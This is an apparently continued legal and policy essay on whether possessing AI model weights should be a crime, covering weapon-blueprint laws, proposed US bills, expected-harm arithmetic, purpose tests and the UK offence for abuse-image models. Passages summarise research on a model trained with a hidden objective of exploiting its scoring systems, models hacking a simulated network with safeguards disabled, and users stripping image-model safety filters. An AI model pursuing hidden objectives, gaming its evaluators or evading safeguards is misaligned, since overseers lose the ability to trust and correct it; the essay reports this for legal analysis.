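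Police have used the offence. The Australian Federal Police's *Man charged by NSW JCTT for possessing plans for firearms* (2021) describes a case in which counter-terrorism officers searched a 26-year-old man under a warrant and allegedly found a blueprint on his phone. They were already investigating the import of gun parts by an alleged supporter of violent extremism, so the file did not prompt the investigation.

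Other Australian governments have followed. South Australia's law took effect on 19 February 2026, and the Australian Capital Territory's government has proposed one. The federal Parliament's *Combatting Antisemitism, Hate and Extremism (Firearms and Customs Laws) Act 2026* makes it an offence to use a telecommunications service to deal with or possess material for making guns and explosives. Parliament's *Bills Digest No. 34, 2025-26* describes this as material that gives instructions for their manufacture or "otherwise facilitates" it. A very broad reading of those words might cover a language model that can explain how to build a bomb, though a court might well refuse to stretch a law on guns and explosives that far.

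New York punishes possession of gun-making code only if the holder intends to make a prohibited item illegally or to pass the code to someone not allowed to have it. Lawmakers first proposed a felony and then reduced it to a misdemeanour, according to *Don’t Repeat NY’s 3D Printing Blunder* (2026) by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. PoliticsHome's *Labour MP welcomes Home Office plan to criminalise 3D guns* reports that the Home Office planned a similar intent test in Britain. EFF objects even to a law this narrow, arguing that someone who prints a gun illegally is already guilty of a crime, so a charge for having the file adds to the sentence without preventing the printing.

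The Australian laws show that a legislature can make a file contraband before anyone turns it into an object. But a gun blueprint has one function. Tasmania Police's *Digital blueprints of firearms and firearm parts* (2024), an information sheet on that state's offence, confirms that a file for making something else does not break the law. In this respect, a blueprint is much more like a purpose-built adapter than a general model.

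A general model is more like a 3D printer, which can make a gun part or a plant pot. New York now requires 3D printers to come with built-in controls, which EFF condemns as surveillance and censorship, but it has not made owning a printer a crime.

### What three proposals would punish

The broadest recent proposal comes from Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a ban on developing or deploying AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first part of the definition includes a system that someone could "easily" modify to reach that level. Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, presents the measure as a way to stop rich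 companies from building machines that humans cannot control.

The bill they introduced in September 2026 covers possession, though the summary does not mention it. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), which is critical of the bill, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "precursor" characteristic, meaning one that could lead to superintelligence. The bill lists six such characteristics. One is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another concerns getting around restrictions to hack into computers. The sponsors have said that today's models can already do both.

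The programmer with the language model could therefore be breaking this law just by keeping it on his computer. The model can help with a grave attack, and if that ability matches the bill's description of hacking, it would not matter that he uses it only to write programs. According to Reason, the criminal penalties extend to reckless violations. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports penalties of up to 20 years in prison in some cases, though these may not include a private person who only kept a file. In November, Casar called for a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI. A law limited to that might not apply to the programmer.

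Republican U.S. senator Josh Hawley's bill, the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, would ban importing AI technology developed or produced in China. Willful violators would face criminal penalties under American export law of up to 20 years in prison, and other violators would face civil penalties. The bill doesn't prohibit possessing a model, so someone who downloaded a Chinese model before the ban began could keep it. It doesn't mention downloading either. A prosecutor could argue that downloading weights from a server in China counts as importing them, but the argument is weaker if the copy was already on an American website.

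Under Hawley's bill, whether a model is covered would depend on where it came from. The bill would cover a harmless Chinese translation model but not an American model that could help with an attack. The U.S. Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee in January 2025.

An older proposal came from Gladstone AI, a company that the US State Department had commissioned to study the risks of advanced AI. In 2024, it recommended that Congress limit the computing power people may use to train models, and it suggested making it a crime to publish the weights of powerful models. These measures would have applied to people who make and release models, not to people who had already downloaded one.

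| | Possession | Downloading | Development | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill, 2026 | Yes | Not named, but the downloader would then possess the model | Yes | Probably, as deployment |
| Hawley's bill on Chinese AI, 2025 | No | Possibly, as importing | If done in China or with Chinese institutions | Possibly, as exporting to China |
| Gladstone AI report, 2024 | No | No | Above a limit on computing power | Yes, for powerful models |

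### The expected-harm argument

Someone who defends a capability test can accept that nearly every holder is harmless. The argument relies on expected harm, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. For a general model, the expected number of extra deaths in a year is

N × p × u × H

where N is the number of holders, p is the chance that any one of them attempts an attack that year, u is the amount by which the model raises an attempt's chance of success, and H is the number of people a successful attack would kill.

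In an example with invented numbers, a million people have the model and each has a one-in-a-million chance of attempting an attack each year, so we should expect one attempt a year. An attacker would succeed 1% of the time without the model and 2% of the time with it, so u is 0.01. If a successful attack kills 10,000 people, the model adds 100 expected deaths a year.

A ban would not prevent all of these deaths, because some attackers would keep their copies. Suppose it prevents a fifth, or 20 deaths, and the model is worth $300 a year to each person who has to give it up. The ban then costs $300 million a year, or $15 million for each death prevented, not counting police, courts and prisons. This estimate depends heavily on the chance of misuse and how much the model helps attackers.

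| Expected attempts | Success without and with the model | Extra deaths a year | Deaths prevented a year | Cost per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One a year | 1% and 11% | 1,000 | 200 | $1.5 million |
| One a year | 1% and 2% | 100 | 20 | $15 million |
| One in ten years | 1% and 2% | 10 | 2 | $150 million |
| One in ten years | 1% and 1.1% | 1 | 0.2 | $1.5 billion |
| One a year | 1% and 1% | 0 | 0 | The ban prevents nothing |

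"Without the model" has to mean that the attacker uses the next best thing available, such as a textbook, a search engine or another model. If the law bans one model while an equally capable one stays legal, u is close to zero. This gives supporters a reason to ban every model of similar ability, but a ban that broad would take a useful tool from many more people.

The size of the attack matters as much as the other terms. If an attack would kill 10 million people instead of 10,000, every figure for deaths rises a thousandfold. Even with one attempt in ten years and a chance of success only a tenth of a percentage point higher, the ban would then prevent an expected 200 deaths a year, at a cost of $1.5 million per death prevented. So someone who fears an engineered pandemic may favour a ban even if they think misuse is very unlikely.

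Nobody can measure a chance of one in ten million, and when the possible harm is enormous, a small change in the guess can reverse the conclusion. The same calculation might justify banning a virology textbook. Because it applies to a rule covering a million people, it cannot show that any one of them deserves prison. A ban could satisfy this calculation and still fail Husak's condition that an offender be culpable for the eventual harm.

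### How much help models give

How terrible an attack would be matters only if the model helps the attacker. For biology, the best experiment so far is somewhat reassuring. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

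This is evidence against a large effect on beginners, but it can't rule out the smaller effects that matter in the calculation. A trial of 153 people could not distinguish a 1% chance of success from a 2% chance, and that difference meant 100 deaths a year in the example. The models tested are also well over a year old. A trained biologist might get more out of them than a novice, or might need them less.

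The evidence on cyberattacks is much more worrying. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every run they completed. The institute had not planted any weaknesses, and both models did original security research. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded, and no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended test network until April.

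The test was easier for the models in some ways because nobody was defending the network, a setup error gave them extra access at the start, and the institute had turned off their safeguards. The last condition is realistic for open weights, since a user can switch off the filters. Still, breaking into a company's network usually causes financial losses rather than deaths, so in most cases H is smaller than for a pandemic. Defenders can also use the same ability to find and repair flaws, and a fair calculation would subtract the attacks this prevents.

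Both OpenAI models are closed, but Epoch AI estimates that the strongest open-weight models lag by four months on average, which suggests that similar abilities could be available to download in the first half of 2027. The lag could be longer for hacking, and longer still for models small enough to run at home.

A supporter of the ban can reasonably say that a legislature should act before that happens, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. This is a good reason to act early, but it supports controlling publication more than punishing possession, since a rule that stops a developer from releasing the weights would leave far fewer holders to punish.

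### What companies would lose

The $300 in the example may be far too low, because companies as well as hobbyists depend on open-weight models. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), both startups and large companies are adopting these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The chairs' examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

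The chairs regard this as a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. That warning supports early action, but it also suggests that a sudden possession offence would be disruptive. The adapter holder can obey a ban by deleting one file, whereas a company that has built its customer service around a model might have to rebuild it first. If the law gave firms no time to do this, their managers could be committing a crime as soon as it took effect.

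The report's remedies are much milder. The chairs recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. American replacements might reduce the risk from China, but a capable American model could help an attacker just as much as a Chinese one, so a capability test would eventually cover American models too.

### Licences and civil penalties

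A legislature could require a licence to possess a dangerous model and punish only people who have the model without a licence. South Australia already does this for gun blueprints. South Australia Police's *New Legislation 3D Digital Blueprints for Firearms* sets out the conditions for research permits. Everyone on a project needs a permit and must be a fit and proper person. Permit holders must guard the files against theft, report a security breach within 24 hours of detecting it, and remove the blueprints from any device before disposing of it.

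These conditions would suit a laboratory that keeps a specialised model with exceptional ability in biology. They make much less sense for a language model that a million people use to write software, because officials would have to vet every user, and nearly all of them could give a good reason for having the model.

Another option is to forbid dangerous models only to people who have already given cause for concern. Section 175b does this for select agents, and a "restricted person" who possesses one faces up to 10 years in prison. Restricted persons include fugitives, people convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, unlawful drug users, some foreign nationals and people who have been committed to a mental institution. A list for AI could be much shorter, perhaps covering people convicted of terrorism or serious computer crime. The language-model holder could then keep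 his model without asking permission, but the law would not cover an attacker with a clean record.

Civil penalties would avoid prison. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes another Hawley bill, which would require developers of the most powerful models to join a federal testing programme and hand over their weights on request. A developer that did not comply could not deploy a model, including by publishing it as open source. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day. The U.S. Senate text also requires the programme to give Congress its test results and options for regulation, which would supply some of the evidence that a possession offence now lacks.

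That bill places its duties on developers, but a legislature could also impose civil penalties on holders. It could fine someone who kept an unlicensed model after a warning and order him to delete it. If he ignored the order, he might deserve a heavier penalty, since by then he would know the model was on the list and that he had no permission to keep it.

Prison for possession is easiest to defend when the model has never been public. If only three laboratories hold the weights of a model that can design a deadly virus, registration is simple, and someone with a stolen copy can hardly claim to have needed it for programming. Once a developer publishes those weights, the same rule would apply to everyone who downloads them, including people with no interest in viruses.

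## Telling a purpose-built model from a general one

A possession offence for purpose-built models works only if courts can recognise such a model. The test must exclude the illustrator's general image model without letting a maker escape by giving his model some lawful use as well. Legislatures have faced the same problem with poisons, hidden microphones, drug pipes and hacking programs, and their wordings would have very different effects if applied to model weights.

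### Mill's poisons

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argues that the state could rightly ban making and selling poison if people bought it only to commit murder. But people also buy poisons for innocent and useful purposes, and a ban would block those uses too. Mill warns that officials could fairly describe almost any legitimate freedom as making some crime easier.

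He wants sellers to label poisons and keep a register of each sale, with the time, the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose. He opposes requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale, because that would make poison expensive and sometimes impossible to get for lawful uses. A register would hardly bother honest buyers and would make it much harder for a poisoner to escape detection.

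Leaving testers aside, an adapter made to produce abuse images is like a poison that people buy only for murder. The language model is more like arsenic, which people also used to kill rats. But a register would be less useful for weights than for arsenic. Arsenic gets used up, so the next poisoner has to buy more, whereas someone who downloads a model can give perfect copies to thousands of people who will never appear in the register.

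Under Mill's condition, any innocent use would defeat a ban, so a maker of abuse models could protect himself by pointing to one customer who used his model for landscapes. Modern laws on criminal tools mostly avoid this problem by using a tool's main purpose as the test.

### From "capable of" to "designed for use"

The broadest wording, a pure capability test, would cover any model "capable of" producing illegal output. It would apply to the illustrator if her model could produce an illegal picture, whether or not she knew it could.

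American wiretap law is narrower. Under Section 2512 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Manufacture, Distribution, Possession, and Advertising of Wire, Oral, or Electronic Communication Intercepting Devices Prohibited*, possessing a device is a crime if the holder knows or has reason to know that its design makes it "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications, and that the device or a part of it has crossed or will cross state lines. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Scope of 18 U.S.C § 2512 Prohibitions*, an archived guide for prosecutors, lists devices Congress meant to cover, such as a transmitter in a martini olive and microphones disguised as wristwatches, cuff links or staplers. Congress did not mean to cover the directional microphones that broadcasters use at sports events, although an eavesdropper could presumably use one.

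The disguise is the main evidence of purpose in these examples, because someone recording a meeting openly doesn't need a microphone that looks like a stapler. A weights file has no such outward sign. Another part of the wiretap law would be easier to apply to AI. According to the Justice Department, a "device" includes a set of parts that someone could readily assemble into one. A similar rule for AI could cover an adapter even though it produces nothing without a base model.

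The Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, covers devices "designed or adapted primarily" for committing certain computer crimes. The drafters debated this wording at length, according to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report*. Some wanted to cover only devices designed exclusively or specifically for crime, but others feared "insurmountable difficulties of proof". The drafters also rejected covering every device and letting guilt depend entirely on the user's intent. They settled on devices "objectively" designed or adapted primarily for an offence, and expected this to exclude most dual-use tools.

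The treaty's possession offence also requires an intention to use the device for one of the listed crimes, so it combines a purpose test with an intent test. The British law on abuse models can apply even if the possessor has no such intention and producing abuse images is not the model's primary purpose.

American drug laws use the phrase "designed for use". In *Hoffman Estates v. The Flipside, Hoffman Estates* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a village ordinance that required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. The court held that "designed for use" covers at least those items that people use mainly with illegal drugs because of features the manufacturer gave them. One example was the roach clip, which holds the end of a cannabis cigarette. The village's police chief testified that he had never seen anyone use one for anything else.

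The words "marketed for use" refer to how a shop sells an item rather than to the item itself. Flipside, the shop that challenged the ordinance, had displayed a drug magazine and books about marijuana and cocaine near its pipes and rolling papers. A lower court had worried that the same reasoning might cover paper clips sold next to *Rolling Stone* magazine. The U.S. Supreme Court left the ordinance in place, but it acknowledged that village officials were confused about some items and that they relied heavily on police officers' judgment.

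Twelve years later, in *Posters 'N' Things, Ltd. v. United States* (1994), the court interpreted a federal law on items "primarily intended or designed for use" with drugs. It held that the phrase refers to how customers in general are likely to use an item, not to what a particular seller wanted. A bong qualifies because its other uses, such as holding flowers, are contrived. Scales, razor blades and mirrors are harder to classify, but the court thought those in a particular shop could qualify because of how the shop displayed them. It did not accept that a box of paper clips becomes drug equipment because one customer remarks that they would make good roach clips.

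The federal law listed eight factors for identifying drug equipment. Congress based the law on a model act whose factors included the owner's statements about an item's use. It left that factor out, and the U.S. Supreme Court treated the omission as a sign that the test was objective. Tennessee's seven factors for abuse models include the defendant's statements, so a Tennessee court would have less reason to ignore those statements.

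The reasoning about shop displays suits a law on sellers better than a law on possession. Suppose someone posts an ordinary image model on an offenders' forum and recommends it for making abuse images. It makes sense to punish him for marketing it for that use. But a man who downloads that copy has the same file as the illustrator, who got hers from the developer. If the advertisement could make a file contraband, his copy would be illegal and hers would not. Where he found the model may be good evidence about him, but it isn't evidence of what the developer made it for.

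### How Germany spared dual-use software

Section 202c of the German criminal code punishes people who prepare certain computer crimes by making, obtaining or supplying a program "whose purpose" is to commit them. When it came into force in August 2007, the maximum sentence was a year in prison. The section does not cover possession alone, but downloading a program is a way of obtaining it.

Three people who worked with or used security software complained to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. One managed a company that broke into clients' networks, with permission, to find weaknesses. Another was a professor who gave his students programs for finding security flaws and knew that a few students had misused them. The third used the Linux operating system and feared that merely installing a common network tool was a crime. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, supported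 the objection that a program has no clear purpose apart from the situation in which someone uses it.

In *BVerfG 2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), the court declined to take up the complaints because it found that the law did not threaten the complainants, but its reasons gave them most of what they wanted. A program falls under section 202c only if someone developed or modified it intending to use it for the listed crimes. Even being especially suitable for those crimes is not enough. The court quoted dictionaries to show that "purpose" means what somebody wants to achieve. It added that treating suitability as purpose would violate the constitutional rule that a criminal law must be definite.

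There must also be outward evidence of the developer's intention, which could come from the program itself or from advertising and distribution clearly aimed at illegal use. The judges left the details to the criminal courts. This is a sensible answer to the Chaos Computer Club, because it makes the developer's purpose decisive without requiring anyone to guess what he was thinking.

The professor's programs therefore fell outside the offence. The security manager's case was harder, because his company also obtained malicious software from dubious internet forums. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court accepted that, as the software's origin showed, criminals had probably written it for crime. The manager avoided liability only because he used it for authorised tests and so lacked the required mental element.

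The decision also mentions German law on forgery, which does refer to equipment's suitability for the crime. Legal commentators have generally read that law as covering only equipment that is useful only for forgery, which excludes a high-quality colour copier. Legal interpretation can therefore make a capability test much narrower. But a legislature that wrote "capable of" into a law on AI could not count on such a narrow reading, and people holding model weights would not know whether they were criminals until a court ruled.

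None of these foreign laws was written for abuse models, but their wordings would probably sort image models as follows.

| Wording | A general image model | A model tuned for lawful adult images |
|---|---|---|
| "Capable of" | Covered if it can produce an illegal picture | Covered if it can produce an illegal picture |
| "Primarily useful" | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| "Designed or adapted primarily" | Not covered | Covered only if the maker's main aim was abuse images |
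| "Designed for use" | Not covered | Depends on its features and how people generally use it |
| "Whose purpose", as the German court read it | Not covered | Covered only if a criminal aim shows in the file or its marketing |
| "Made or adapted for use" (UK) | Not covered | Arguable if abuse images were one aim among several |

An adapter that someone plainly made for abuse images would fall under nearly any of them.

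### Why weights are harder

The German court's test works best when an expert can read a program. In malicious software, the expert may find instructions to steal passwords and hide the theft, which are hard to explain innocently. A weights file contains no such instructions. An examiner can run the model to learn what it produces, but the output reveals an ability that the maker may never have wanted.

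A different problem is that models are easy to alter. A purpose-built image model may differ from an ordinary one only by a small adapter, and a user can permanently merge the adapter's changes into the base model. The result is a single file that is nearly all the work of a company with lawful aims. A law that applied only when most of the file was made for an unlawful purpose would not cover it. The word "adapted" solves this problem by making the alteration the thing the court considers, but the prosecution then has to show what the alteration was meant to achieve.

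Users can also merge models by combining their weights, for instance by averaging them. A merged image model might combine one source tuned for portraits, another for comic-book art and a third for abuse images. The user who merged them may have wanted better portraits and known nothing about the third source. That source's effect may persist, weaken greatly or disappear in the merged file. The American and German tests are both based on the person who designed the thing, but this file has at least four makers with different purposes.

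### What researchers can infer from a model

Recent experiments on language models suggest that examiners may be able to work out what a model was trained for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated systems that scored its answers. They then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them about this objective. Three teams, which had the weights and the training data, found it. The fourth could only send the model requests and failed. Police who seize a laptop will have the weights but may not have the training data, which could be on a stranger's computer in another country.

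*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the problem police would face. It compares the internal activity of fine-tuned language models with that of the originals as they process the start of random text unrelated to the fine-tuning. The differences revealed the general subject of the fine-tuning. The method worked well because the training was narrow, and broader training left much weaker traces.

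Adapters are usually trained on narrow data, so a similar method might identify an adapter's subject. That would be very useful evidence if the subject were abuse. But it would not settle the adapter holder's case, where everybody already knows the subject is a named child and the dispute is over how the maker intended to use her likeness. These experiments used language models, and the methods may work less well on image models.

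If developers could easily leave a dangerous ability out of a model, its presence would suggest that somebody had wanted it there. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes language models with nearly 7 billion weights, trained from scratch on text with dangerous biology removed. The models still lacked most of this knowledge after further training on about 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of the kind of text removed. The filtering did not harm their unrelated abilities, but they could still use dangerous information supplied in a request.

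This is promising for specialised knowledge, but image models can combine things they learned separately. A developer who removes every abuse image from the training data may still end up with a model that can produce a new one. So for now, a model's ability to produce an illegal picture is weak evidence that anybody intended it to.

### 999 lawful holders for each offender

A court could avoid all these difficulties by ignoring purpose and considering only what a model can do. The harm done by such a test would depend on how many holders misuse the model.

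Suppose a million people have a general image model, and one in a thousand uses it to make illegal pictures. A capability test would cover all of them, including 999 people who had done nothing wrong with the model for each offender. Even if misuse were ten times as common, the ratio would be 99 to one. By contrast, if 10,000 people had an adapter made for abuse images and nine in ten had used it, there would be nine offenders for each person who had not.

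The real rates are unknown, but it is hard to imagine that most holders of a popular general model are offenders. Supporters of a capability test must therefore rely on the size of the harm, as they can for a deadly virus. That argument is much weaker for the illustrator's model, because the law can already punish the people who make the illegal pictures.

Under a rule on what a model is "primarily" used for, a court would have to choose between counting pictures and counting people, which can give different answers. Suppose a model has 999,000 lawful holders who each make 100 pictures a year and 1,000 offenders who each make 100,000. The lawful holders produce 99.9 million pictures and the offenders 100 million, so just over half of the model's output is illegal although 99.9% of its holders are innocent. The reasoning in *Posters 'N' Things* favours counting people, since it concerns how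 customers in general are likely to use an item. That seems right for a possession offence, which punishes people for holding the model.

Base rates also limit automatic screening under a purpose test. Suppose a website hosts a million adapters, of which 1,000 are purpose-built, and a program classifies 99% of each kind correctly. It will flag 990 purpose-built adapters and 9,990 lawful ones, so only about 9% of the flagged files will be purpose-built. That may be good enough to choose files for a person to review, but not to convict anyone. If police instead tested 1,000 files from an offenders' forum and half were purpose-built, the same program would flag 495 correctly and only 5 wrongly. Where police find a file can therefore matter more than how accurate the test is.

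### How far the British wording reaches

The UK government has assured AI developers that the offence will not cover them. Its factsheet describes the targets as offenders who optimise models "specifically" to make abuse images, but section 46A contains neither that word nor an exemption for developers. They have to rely on the requirement that the model was made or adapted "for use" in creating such images.

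Politicians described the offence in different ways. In Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2025), the minister Jess Phillips told a Commons committee that the offence concerned "fine-tuned" models that offenders use. Harriet Cross, speaking for the opposition, welcomed its "deliberately broad terms", which she thought would stop offenders from using technical arguments to escape. According to Westminster Brief, Baroness Kidron told the Lords in March 2026 that the government had narrowed her original proposal to files "deliberately and exclusively created" for abuse.

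Kidron's description is narrower than the Act, which does not contain the word "exclusively". If it did, a maker could escape liability by also advertising his model for swimwear photographs. English courts can sometimes consult a minister's clear statement in Parliament when an Act is ambiguous, but Kidron was not a minister, and Phillips did not explain what should happen to a model with mixed purposes.

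A model tuned on lawful pornography showing adults may also be able to produce abuse images, and its maker may know that a few users will try. On an ordinary reading, he has not made it "for use" in creating them, just as a knife maker who knows that some customers will stab people does not make knives for that purpose. The government's assurance holds in this case. But if the model maker's messages showed that he also wanted to attract customers who would make abuse images, a prosecutor could argue that the same file was contraband, because the Act does not require abuse images to be the main use.

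Cartoons raise a further difficulty. British law can treat a drawing as a prohibited image of a child if it gives the impression that the person shown is a child, whatever age the artist assigns to the character. Someone who tunes a model for pornographic comics about youthful-looking adults might therefore be making a CSA image-generator without thinking of it as one, because he means to produce drawings that the law may treat as showing children. A court would need to look at many of the model's typical drawings, and reasonable people might disagree about whether they give that impression.

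Some users remove an image model's safety filter without training the model to depict any new subject. If the filter blocked all nudity, removing it helps an artist who draws adult nudes as well as an offender. Without more evidence, the removal looks like adapting the model for nudity in general. An advertisement recommending the altered model for abuse images would greatly strengthen the prosecution's case, at least against the person who altered the model.

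"Facilitating" describes what someone made a thing for, not merely what it turns out to help with, so the word leaves these limits in place even though a general model helps an offender who uses it. A program that sharpens blurred photographs may improve an illegal picture, but nobody made it for that. The word may, however, cover training data. A man who sorts and labels photographs of a neighbour's child to train an abuse adapter has probably made "information in electronic form" that is meant to facilitate abuse images. He could be guilty before any model exists, much as he could be under the data offence in Chaney's Australian bill.

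The Act is least clear about merged models. If a user adds a purpose-built adapter to a portrait model because he wants abuse images, he has plainly adapted the model to make them. If he does not know what the adapter was for, he has made the merged file for portraits, but a prosecutor might argue that it still contains a component made to produce abuse images. The Act gives no rule about how much of a component must remain after merging. A court could reasonably require proof that the merged file still makes abuse images noticeably easier to produce.

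Parliament accepted that the offence does not cover general models. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, complained in the same Lords debate that the bill did not address general models that users could easily manipulate. Lord Russell called models designed mainly for abuse "the tip of the iceberg". Both wanted duties on the companies that supply general models, not a wider possession offence. Their approach would not criminalise the illustrator either.

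### The evidence a court would need

The maker's records are the best evidence of purpose, especially messages with a customer who ordered the file or notes on which results the maker was trying to improve. A file name is weaker evidence because anybody can change it.

If a small adapter's training data consists entirely of abuse images, that is strong evidence that it was built for abuse. Finding some abuse images in a large general model's training data is much weaker evidence. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 1,000 confirmed abuse images through a public dataset that listed billions of pictures from the web. Developers had carelessly used that dataset to train general image models, which they had not built for abuse.

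When the records and data are missing, an authorised examiner could compare the altered model with its base. If the alteration makes abuse images much more realistic but leaves portraits, landscapes and adult nudes as they were, that would be strong evidence that it was made to produce abuse images. If it improves every kind of human figure equally, the result would favour the defence. An adapter for a particular child's likeness would be harder to judge this way, because it should improve any picture of that child, including an innocent one.

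Nobody yet knows how reliable such comparisons would be in a criminal case, but a blind test could measure this. The police could give independent examiners several hundred adapters whose history is known from confessions and seized records, mixed with lawful ones. The lawful ones should include plenty of adult-content and portrait adapters, because those are the easiest to mistake. The examiners would judge each file without knowing where it came from. If they wrongly classed one lawful adapter in twenty as illegal, no court should convict on the file alone, and prosecutors would need the maker's words or the training data. If they almost never made that mistake, prosecutors could rely much more on the file itself.

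## What the holder must know, and who needs a defence

A legislature has to decide what the prosecution must prove about the holder's knowledge and intentions. Even if examiners can show that somebody made an adapter for abuse images, the man who has it on his laptop may not know that. He may not know he has the file, or he may know he has it but not what it can produce. He may have seen it reproduce a child's face without knowing whether an offender or the child's grandfather trained it. He may also know everything about it and have no plan to run it.

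The hardest thing for a holder to know is often what the model can do. Developers learn this mainly by testing the finished model, and users sometimes discover abilities that the tests missed. It would be harsh to blame the illustrator for not knowing something about her image model that its developer didn't know either. She can't easily find out, because the direct way to check whether the model can draw an illegal picture is to ask for one, and if it works she may have committed a crime. A law that punished people who should have known what their models could do would give careful people a reason to make the images it was meant to prevent.

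### Rifles and drug pipes

The U.S. Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Staples v. United States* (1994). Harold Staples owned a rifle designed to fire one shot at a time, but someone had filed away a metal stop and fitted parts from a military weapon, so it could fire continuously. That made it a machine gun, and possessing an unregistered one carried up to 10 years in prison. The statute had no explicit knowledge requirement. Staples said that the rifle had never fired automatically while he had it and that he didn't know it could.

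The court held that the prosecution had to prove the defendant knew of the features that made the rifle a machine gun. Americans have long owned guns lawfully, so having one doesn't warn a person that he may be breaking the law, the way having a hand grenade would. The severe penalty was another reason not to convict people who didn't know. Jurors could still infer knowledge from the circumstances, and anyone who had fired the gun in automatic mode would know.

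In this respect an open-weight model is more like a rifle than a grenade, because so many people have one for ordinary reasons. But Staples would have learned what his rifle could do by firing it once, whereas someone could use a language model to write software for years without learning that it can help with a grave attack.

The *Staples* rule would protect the holder only until he learned what his model could do. If a laboratory published tests showing that the model could break into company networks, and he read the results, he would then know everything the prosecution has to prove under a capability test, even though neither the model nor his use of it had changed. People who follow safety research most closely would lose this protection first. Congress could also remove it for everyone by stating clearly that the offence doesn't require such knowledge, because *Staples* is only a rule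 for interpreting statutes.

Knowing a tool's purpose is usually a better sign of blame. In *Posters 'N' Things*, the drug equipment case decided on the same day as *Staples*, the court judged the equipment by an objective standard but still required the seller to know that customers in general were likely to use the items with drugs. The seller didn't have to know what any particular customer would do, or that the law classed the items as drug paraphernalia. By the same reasoning, a person who knows that an adapter is for making abuse images can't defend himself by saying he didn't know about the law against it.

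### Boxes with unknown contents

English courts have often been less forgiving. In 2007 the Court of Appeal upheld the convictions of two men who had an electric stun gun and said they thought it was a torch, because the firearms offence didn't require them to know what it was.

The older cases concern drugs in containers. In *Warner v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1968), a man collected two boxes from a café. One contained scent, which he sold as a sideline, and the other about 20,000 amphetamine tablets. He said he thought both contained scent. The judges in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, disagreed about when someone who possesses a box also possesses its contents.

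The Court of Appeal simplified the rule in *R v McNamara* (1988), in which a man carrying a box of cannabis resin on his motorcycle said he thought it held pornographic or pirated films. The prosecution had to prove that he controlled the box, that he knew he had it and that it contained something, and that the contents were in fact the drug. He then had to prove that he neither believed nor suspected the contents were a drug, and had no reason to.

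Someone who downloads a compressed folder knows that it contains something, even if he never opens it. In *R v Okoro* (2018), which involved illegal images received through a messaging app, the Court of Appeal held that the defendant had to know he had images but not what they showed. His ignorance of their content was a matter for his defence. If a court applied the same approach to weights, the prosecution would have little trouble proving possession of a file the user had downloaded, but more trouble if another program had fetched it without the user noticing.

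### Who has to prove ignorance

Section 46A(3) follows this pattern. The accused must prove that he didn't know what the file was and, in the text published by the UK government, "did not have cause to suspect" it. In English law, a defendant who has to prove something must normally show that it is more likely than not to be true.

He must prove both parts, so the defence fails if he had cause to suspect, even if he never did. In a 2018 case on funding terrorism, the UK Supreme Court held that the test under a similar phrase is what a reasonable person would suspect from the information the accused had. A court would probably read section 46A(3) similarly.

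Parliament treated people who run websites differently. Section 77 of the same Act makes it an offence to run, moderate or help maintain an internet service with the intention of facilitating child sexual exploitation. The maximum sentence is 10 years, and the prosecution must prove the intention. It is odd that a website moderator gets this protection and someone with one file on a disk doesn't, although the moderator's higher maximum sentence partly explains the difference.

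Reverse burdens are controversial because a jury may have to convict someone it thinks could well be innocent. Article 6(2) of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees the presumption of innocence, but it doesn't forbid every reverse burden. English courts ask whether the burden serves a legitimate aim and is reasonable and proportionate. They consider what the defendant has to prove, how easily he can prove it, how hard the prosecution's task would otherwise be, and the possible punishment.

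If the burden is unfair, the Human Rights Act 1998 lets a court read "prove" as requiring the defendant only to point to enough evidence to raise the issue, which lawyers call an evidential burden. The prosecution must then disprove his account beyond reasonable doubt.

The House of Lords favoured the lighter reading in *R v Lambert* (2001), in which a man with a bag of cocaine said he didn't know what was in it. His offence could carry a life sentence, and his knowledge was central to whether he deserved blame. The judges' view on this point wasn't strictly binding, because most of them held that the 1998 Act didn't apply to his trial. Two years later, in *R v Johnstone*, the Lords accepted a full reverse burden for people accused of dealing in counterfeit goods, partly because traders know that counterfeits are common and can check their suppliers.

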